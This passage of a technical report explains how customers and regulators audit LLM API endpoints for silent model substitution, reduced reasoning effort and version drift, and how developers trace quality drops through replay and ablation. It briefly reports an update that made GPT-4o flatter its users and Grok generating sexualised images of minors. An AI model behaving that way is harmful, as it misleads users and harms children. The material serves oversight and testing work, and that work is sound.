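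*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a signal that is less affected by settings, using questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. These facts are obscure enough that models answer differently, but familiar enough that one model gives the same answer each time. One question is about the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer for GPT-5.4 is 126 °C. A wrong answer is just as useful if the model repeats it. The auditor measures how often the trusted endpoint's answers differ from its stored ones and takes a cautious upper limit for that rate. The test rejects another endpoint only if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than that limit.

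With role prompts, retrieved documents and temperatures up to 0.7, this test raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model and caught all 60 substitutions. Four other tests each raised between 6 and 29 false alarms in the same 30 trials. Fang and colleagues chose the settings and ran the competing software themselves, which may have favoured their own method, but that alone can't explain 29 false alarms in 30 trials.

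Their test is this robust because it overlooks some real differences. It accepted all nine tested endpoints that served quantized models, so it wouldn't help a developer worried about lost precision. It also missed 13 of 85 cases in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, since a stronger model can often answer the same questions as a weaker one.

Stored answers can also go out of date. All 16 models stayed consistent with their stored answers for seven weeks. In a retest of 11 endpoints after 179 days, only GLM-5 had drifted, with its rate of disagreement rising from 4.2 to 16.5 percent.

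A relay can also replace the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this when the claimed model's weights are public. The test runs the claimed model separately and calculates how surprising each of the endpoint's replies is under that model. A different temperature shifts these scores across the whole batch, while occasional substitution affects only some replies. The test therefore fits one temperature to the batch, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

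They set the alarm threshold by running the right model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When the configurations left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5 to 26.9 percent in one set of tests.

### Testing the reasoning effort

An endpoint can serve the right model but run it at a lower reasoning effort than the customer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests for this by comparing an endpoint with itself. The test sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort level and once at a lower one. If the endpoint applies the setting, the reply at the paid level should be better more often. If it secretly runs both requests at the lower level, either reply is equally likely to be better.

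Out of *d* pairs without a tie, let *s* be the number that the paid reply wins. The evidence against cheating is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ᵈ⁻ˢ df

where *f* stands for the fraction of their money that an imaginary gambler bets on the paid reply each time. If the relay cheats, the gambler's expected winnings are zero, so a large *E* is unlikely. The auditor certifies the endpoint once *E* reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever certifying a cheat below 5 percent. After *n* straight wins, *E* equals (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (n + 1). That is 18.1 after six wins and 31.9 after seven, so seven straight wins, or 14 requests, are enough.

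The test worked on 20 of 27 models. It failed on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, because they did about as well on the puzzles at low effort as at high effort. For Claude Fable 5.2, an audit would have cost more than $10. On seven commercial relays, 20 of 89 audits ended without certification. Nine of these looked like downgrades, and in the other eleven the relay seemed to run low-effort requests at a higher level, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token.

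This method would not have settled the complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol. If a vendor reduces the reasoning at "high" but keeps it well above "low", the high-effort replies still win, though less often, and the endpoint may still pass. To detect the reduction, the customer would need earlier results for comparison, and those are noisy. On a channel that did not change the effort setting, the effort customers paid for gave Gemini 3 Flash an advantage of 26 percentage points on October 24 and 7 points on November 26. With only 38 and 50 pairs, chance could explain much of that difference.

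| Test | Requests per audit | Detection | False alarms | Honest variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 250, plus 5,000 once for the reference | More than 99.5% correct decisions for four models | At most 8% for those four, as implied by the previous column | A neutral system prompt can trigger rejection |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 20, one token each | 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Unknown on live endpoints, since no host confirmed a change | New hardware or software counts as a change |
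| Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier | 0 of 16, later 0 of 28 | 2 false alarms in 80 trials across all 16 models |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | With 10% of requests replaced, at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings and 0% in the worst | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | A host's own system prompt triggered 79% to 99% of audits |
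| Zhang and colleagues | 14 or more | 96.3% of downgraded services failed | No honest service failed, for the 20 models that the test can handle | More pairs needed when the two levels are closer |

Some of these error rates are uncertain. Even 44 retests without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. A developer who runs a weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would get two or three false alarms a year on average.

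### API scores and chat interfaces

Results for the same model name can also differ between the API and the vendor's own app, as Klem and Peters found for sycophancy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found differences on ordinary benchmarks too (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. They turned off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search.

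All seven systems were less accurate in the chat interfaces, by 3.4 percentage points on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it was 19 points. Repeated answers were also slightly less consistent in the chat interfaces.

The gap can change which model scores higher. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8 to 93.9 percent). The correlation between the API and interface rankings averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was weakest where the scores were close together, so a small lead on an API leaderboard is weak evidence of how the chat products compare.

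Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the interface results through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the interface, but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the reasoning setting had a small effect in one test. The remaining gap may come from a layer that outsiders can't set, or the interface and the API may use different versions of the model. Wang and colleagues couldn't verify whether the versions matched. Either way, a team that uses API scores to choose a chat product for its staff hasn't tested that product.

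### Certificates for a changing system

An auditor who certifies a model has the same problem over time. Suppose a regulator tests a model before release and finds that it refuses dangerous requests. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a finding "bound" if a later party can use the model's name to reach the system the regulator tested, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound finding may still be true, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system now behind the name.

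According to the paper, the EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and ongoing audits for high-risk uses and for models that pose systemic risks, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Rules like these work only if someone can tell when a system has changed enough to matter. A model's name can stay the same through such a change, as GPT-4o's did when an update made it flatter its users. The backend identifier changes too often to be a useful signal. An auditor who investigated every new one would have had 223 cases for gpt-4.1 in two months, most of them probably harmless.

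Fixes are hard to check for the same reason. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix. Without that information, a regulator can test today's Grok but can't tell whether it is the fixed version.

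The survey of identifiers doesn't show that any certificate is no longer valid, since Ristea and Mavroudis did not report whether the answers differed. If the configurations differ only in their chips, a finding about refusals may hold for all of them. But an auditor can't tell this from the identifier and has to test again, either on a fixed schedule or when an outside test detects a possible change.

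### Hardware attestation

Vendors could give auditors stronger evidence by running models in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that isolates what runs inside it. The vendor commits to a set of weights and a serving configuration when the system starts. The hardware issues a report that ties this configuration to a signing key, and the system signs every answer with that key. An auditor can check that a signed answer came from the certified configuration without seeing the weights.

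Attestation would catch changes that outside tests can miss. A vendor that knows an auditor's questions could tune a new system to answer them as the old one did, but the new configuration would still produce a different attestation report. Attestation requires the vendor's cooperation and an honest setup, and it offers no protection if the vendor controls the whole attestation system.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle, though they don't estimate it. Vendors would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering work and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI. Vendors could instead prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

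Someone would also have to decide what the report covers. If every identifier in the survey stood for a separate configuration, gpt-4.1 would have needed 223 approved reports in two months. A regulator could shorten the list by leaving out the serving software, but then attestation would not reveal faults like those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and outside tests for continuous monitoring. To make the tests harder to game, they suggest publishing some questions, keeping others private, and replacing questions regularly. If an endpoint's answers to the public questions stay the same while its answers to the private ones change, the vendor may have tuned the system to pass.

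## How to find out which layer changed an output

Outside tests can tell a developer that an endpoint has changed, but most investigations start with worse answers, and the endpoint is only one possible cause. The developer may have edited the prompt, a colleague may have replaced a help page, or customers may be asking harder questions. A developer can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Store every request exactly as it left the harness, with everything the vendor returned.
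2. Replay old requests, which means sending them again, and compare the new results with the old ones.
3. Undo recent changes one at a time.
4. If no single change explains the drop, undo changes together.
5. Run a fixed set of prompts on the live system at regular intervals, to have results from before the next fault.

### How teams check their systems now

Many teams lack what they would need to find out which layer changed an output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 deployed agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Among the 31 people who answered the survey question about checking outputs, 74 percent used human reviewers, 52 percent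 used another model as a judge and 42 percent used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because so few people answered. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades broke its agent. Running both costs money, but it also preserves the old system for comparison.

A team may have test results and still be unable to use them. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had trouble turning results into improvements. Often they couldn't tell which component was at fault. When one tester called a chatbot patronizing, the team couldn't tell from that whether to change the persona, the tone or the length of the answers. Only six of the 19 described keeping records of their evaluation methods. The paper also cites a study in which Microsoft teams spent 76.6 percent of their evaluation effort on manual testing.

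There is less evidence on which practices catch faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents and 13.7 percent of those in other cloud services. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had raised the alarm or when they had a written troubleshooting guide. The comparison may overstate the benefit of monitors, because they tend to catch simple failures such as an expired key, while users report strange answers. The monitors raised false alarms in 11.0 percent of cases.

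None of these studies compares similar teams with and without a given practice. The evidence for using replays and ablations therefore comes mostly from individual investigations, such as xAI's and Anthropic's.

### What to store

A developer who keeps only the question and the answer can't reconstruct what the model received. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a format that also records the full input and output messages, tool definitions, parameters, token counts and times for each model call. For the kettle shop, such a record would include the help page as the model received it that day, with the old 14-day limit.

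The developer should also store the version of the harness and whatever the vendor returns about the request, such as the model's name, a request identifier and the reason the answer ended. Default settings should be recorded separately because they don't appear in the request. If the developer never set the effort level and the vendor changes the default, the change won't appear in the log.

Customers' messages are sensitive, so a team may prefer to store only a sample. The sample should be random. Suppose the assistant answers a certain kind of question correctly 80 percent of the time and the team saves only its failures. If the team replays the saved questions on the same system, it will get about 80 percent of them right, so even a change that had no effect would look like a successful fix.

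### Splitting a drop into two parts

In an invented example, the shop's assistant succeeds on 92 percent of a random sample of 500 requests in March and 84 percent of a new sample of 500 in June. The developer then sends the March requests through the June system, which succeeds on 91 percent.

Let R(S, X) be the success rate of system *S* on requests *X*, with 0 for March and 1 for June. Then

R(S₁, X₁) − R(S₀, X₀) = [R(S₁, X₀) − R(S₀, X₀)] + [R(S₁, X₁) − R(S₁, X₀)]

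84 − 92 = (91 − 92) + (84 − 91) = −1 − 7

One point of the drop comes from the system and seven from the new requests. Before rewriting the prompt, the developer should find out what customers asked in June that they hadn't asked in March.

Researchers use similar calculations to explain why a model does worse on new data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the drop in performance into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how inputs relate to the right answer. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares such methods to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain gaps between groups.

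The result depends on which change comes first. Suppose the developer can still run the March system and tries it on the June requests:

| | March requests | June requests |
|---|---|---|
| March system | 92% | 88% |
| June system | 91% | 84% |

On the June requests, the new system lowers the score by four points instead of one. This could happen if a new filter blocks some warranty questions, which were rare in March. The system's measured effect therefore depends on whether the system or the requests are changed first. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles this with Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. Here they attribute 2.5 points of the drop to the system and 5.5 to the requests. But the developer can calculate them only if the March system still exists, and the vendor may have retired the model.

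### Three kinds of replay

In the example, "the system" meant everything except the customer's message. A developer can divide it further by reusing more of the stored request.

| What the replay reuses | What comes from today's system | Where to look if results are worse |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request, word for word | The vendor's layers | The vendor, host or router |
| The customer's message, old documents and old tool results | The vendor's layers and the developer's prompt, tool definitions and harness | The developer's own changes, if the word-for-word replay was fine |
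| The customer's message only | Everything else | The documents, the search or the tools, if the other two replays were fine |

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a replay with recorded tool results "mock" and one against live systems "live". A live replay may give a different result only because the data has changed since the original run, for example because a parcel has arrived. It can also do damage if the assistant can issue refunds, so the developer has to replay those requests against a test copy of the order system, or customers may be refunded twice.

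Mock replay avoids both problems, but a changed model may request an order that the recording doesn't contain. *Chronicle* (2026), a replay tool, runs new code for some steps of an agent's work, takes the rest from the record, and checks that the number of calls to each recorded step still matches. On six recorded failures, a full replay from the record reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model. Replay is therefore useful for testing a fix to the surrounding code, but it doesn't show how the model would behave today.

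Even without a model, an exact replay can depend on details that nobody recorded. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the code from 71 failed agent runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. With the recorded settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches that this reset removed were only in the printed output, so a developer who cares about the final state of the database can ignore many of them.

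The grading has to stay the same too. If a model graded the March answers and its vendor has since updated that model, the developer should regrade those answers, using expected answers that are still correct.

### Why small drops escape notice

Random variation makes small drops hard to detect. Suppose a change lowers the true success rate from 80 to 77 percent. For an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month, that means 3,000 more failures. To detect the drop with two separate samples, a team needs *n* tasks per version:

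n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of this size (80 percent power). Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* is an online calculator for this formula. With these rates, the formula gives about 2,940 tasks per version. With 200 per version, a team would detect the drop about 11 percent of the time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

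Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number. Most tasks are easy or hard for both versions, so only those whose results differ provide evidence of a change. If φ is the share of tasks whose result flips in either direction and δ is the drop, then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (φ − δ²) / δ²

| Share of tasks that flip | Tasks needed to detect a drop of three points |
|---|---|
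| 33.8% (the versions' results are unrelated) | 2,940 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case that needs about 969 questions. He also recommends having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of his examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

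These calculations assume the tasks are independent. Ten questions about the same help page tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test. Ignoring the groups makes a test look more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

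The shop's 500 replayed requests can't establish that the system lost one point. Suppose 20 requests that succeeded in March now fail and 15 that failed now succeed. If each of these 35 changes were equally likely to go either way, 20 or more would be new failures about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the seven-point effect of the new requests is much stronger. Its 95 percent margin of error is about four points, so the true effect is probably between 3 and 11 points.

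### Undoing changes one at a time and together

If replay points to the developer's own layers, the next step is to undo every recent change at once. If the score doesn't recover, the cause is elsewhere. If it does, the developer can undo one change at a time and run the same tasks after each. With ten changes and a 5 percent false-alarm rate per test, the chance of blaming at least one harmless change is about 40 percent, so the developer should confirm any suspect on fresh tasks.

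Undoing changes one at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of them, as in the earlier example of two brevity instructions in the prompt. Testing each change alone before release can miss it too.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) measured a real combination in a tool-using agent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The agent answered questions that require facts from several pages. The scores measure how well its answers matched the right ones, averaged over ten runs of 100 questions.

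| | No reasoning format | With a reasoning format |
|---|---|---|
| No planning instruction | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| With a planning instruction | 0.222 | 0.181 |

Neither addition alone caused a statistically significant drop, but the two together did. The interaction, which is the part of the result that the separate effects don't explain, is

0.181 − 0.222 − 0.215 + 0.233 = −0.023

More than half of the full 0.052 drop is the sum of two small losses. Both additions looked harmless mainly because the test was too small to detect their separate effects. Across all 32 combinations of five components, Liu found that adding up the separate effects predicted the scores better than a statistical model with an extra term for every pair. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, the components made almost no difference.

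Interactions seem larger in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems with 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgent language. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8 percent with no additions. The researchers predicted that it would solve 85.4 percent with a JSON format, an expert persona and a moderately urgent tone together, based on the effect of each alone. It actually solved 73.2 percent, slightly less than with no additions. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version showed no such pattern.

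The size of that interaction is uncertain because every prediction relies on the same baseline. The predicted score is the sum of the three single-addition scores minus twice the baseline score. If chance had lowered the baseline by three points, every prediction for that model would be six points too high. Jadhav and colleagues collected only one answer per problem, so they couldn't rule this out.

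Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and almost none involve more than six. Ten changes make only 45 pairs, and one test run can cover many of them. But NIST's research concerns failures that are easy to recognise, while detecting a three-point drop in a score takes hundreds of tasks for each combination.

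A fractional factorial design tests only some of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes one that tests 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between two components don't distort the estimates for single components. The design can't always distinguish one pair's interaction from another's, so a developer who finds a pair that appears to interact should test it separately.

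### A fixed set of prompts on the live system

Replay is useful after a complaint, but a team can detect some changes earlier by running a fixed set of prompts every day or week. The set should test behaviour that customers depend on but the prompt doesn't request, such as the travel assistant's visa reminders. The test prompts should take the same route as real traffic, and they should run in new sessions because a single session may stay on one server.

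The team should first run the set twice on the same system to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions. An identical rerun changed whether the answer was right on 1.3 percent of them, and moving to another type of GPU changed it on 2.7 percent. Neither made the model less accurate overall. Products that sample at higher temperatures will see more of these changes. In the same study, a temperature of 0.3 produced them on about 20 percent of the questions in another benchmark.

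The direction of the flips matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of the model. One flipped 8.7 percent of the results without losing accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0 percent and lost 0.8 points. An alarm based on the number of flips would have treated the two almost alike. Their test instead checks whether significantly more than half of the flips are from right to wrong.

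A small test set catches only large faults. With 300 tasks and a flip rate of 10 percent, the smallest drop a team can reliably detect is about five points. To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. On one benchmark, this removed nearly half of the questions but kept 86 percent of the flips in one test and 89 percent in another. Teams testing a live product should still keep some easy questions, because a broken parser or a new filter can make the assistant fail on requests it has always handled.

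The team also needs to grade fresh samples of real traffic or use a drift monitor, because a fixed test set can't show that customers have started asking about something else.

### Limits in code and requests in a prompt

Developers don't need to diagnose faults that the software makes impossible. A developer can write "never refund more than $100" in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. If the model fails to follow it in one out of 2,000 relevant conversations, 10,000 of them will produce about five excessive refunds, and a model update can change that rate. If the function that pays the refund rejects larger amounts, the limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the check works and the model has no other way to pay. Putting the limit in the tool's description is not enough if the function accepts larger amounts.

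Pan and colleagues found that teams made unreliable agents usable largely through such restrictions. One agent that investigates system faults can read data and write bug reports but can't modify the live system. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where software checks their changes before release. Some teams hide the real system behind a simpler interface with fewer actions, or give the agent only the permissions of the person using it. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

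A limit in code also gives the developer a count of blocked attempts. If the refund function usually blocks two a week and suddenly blocks 40, some other layer has probably changed, and the developer learns this before any customer receives too much money.

Code can check simple requirements, such as whether an answer contains the word "visa", but not whether the advice is clear or kind. Checks can also cause faults. If a length limit cuts off the end of an answer, the customer may blame the model, so the log should contain the answer both before and after the checks.

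### What a developer can't diagnose without the vendor

A word-for-word replay can show that answers have become worse on the vendor's side, but it can't show which layer caused the change. New weights, a hidden prompt, a stricter filter and a serving fault can all produce the same bad answer, and the developer can't remove them one at a time to find the cause. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, infrastructure problems caused 27.2 percent and configuration problems 24.5 percent. In one example, faulty GPUs made a model write gibberish, and a customer couldn't have seen that the GPUs were faulty.

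If several hosts offer the same model, the developer can send the stored requests to each. If quality drops at only one host, that host's software or hardware is a more likely cause than the weights, although the hosts may be running different versions. The developer can also check the returned metadata for refusals and fallbacks. Beyond that, only the vendor can find the cause, and request identifiers and pairs of old and new answers will help it more than a general complaint.

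Some faults disappear before anyone outside can investigate them. In Microsoft's data, 19.7 percent of the serious incidents resolved themselves, and engineers ended another 15.2 percent by restoring an earlier version. Once a fault is gone, replaying the same requests gives good answers again, so the stored responses are the only evidence the developer has.

A developer can often restore the service by switching to another model or host, without knowing the cause. Microsoft's engineers also tend to restore service before they find the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by changing code, because other remedies were faster.
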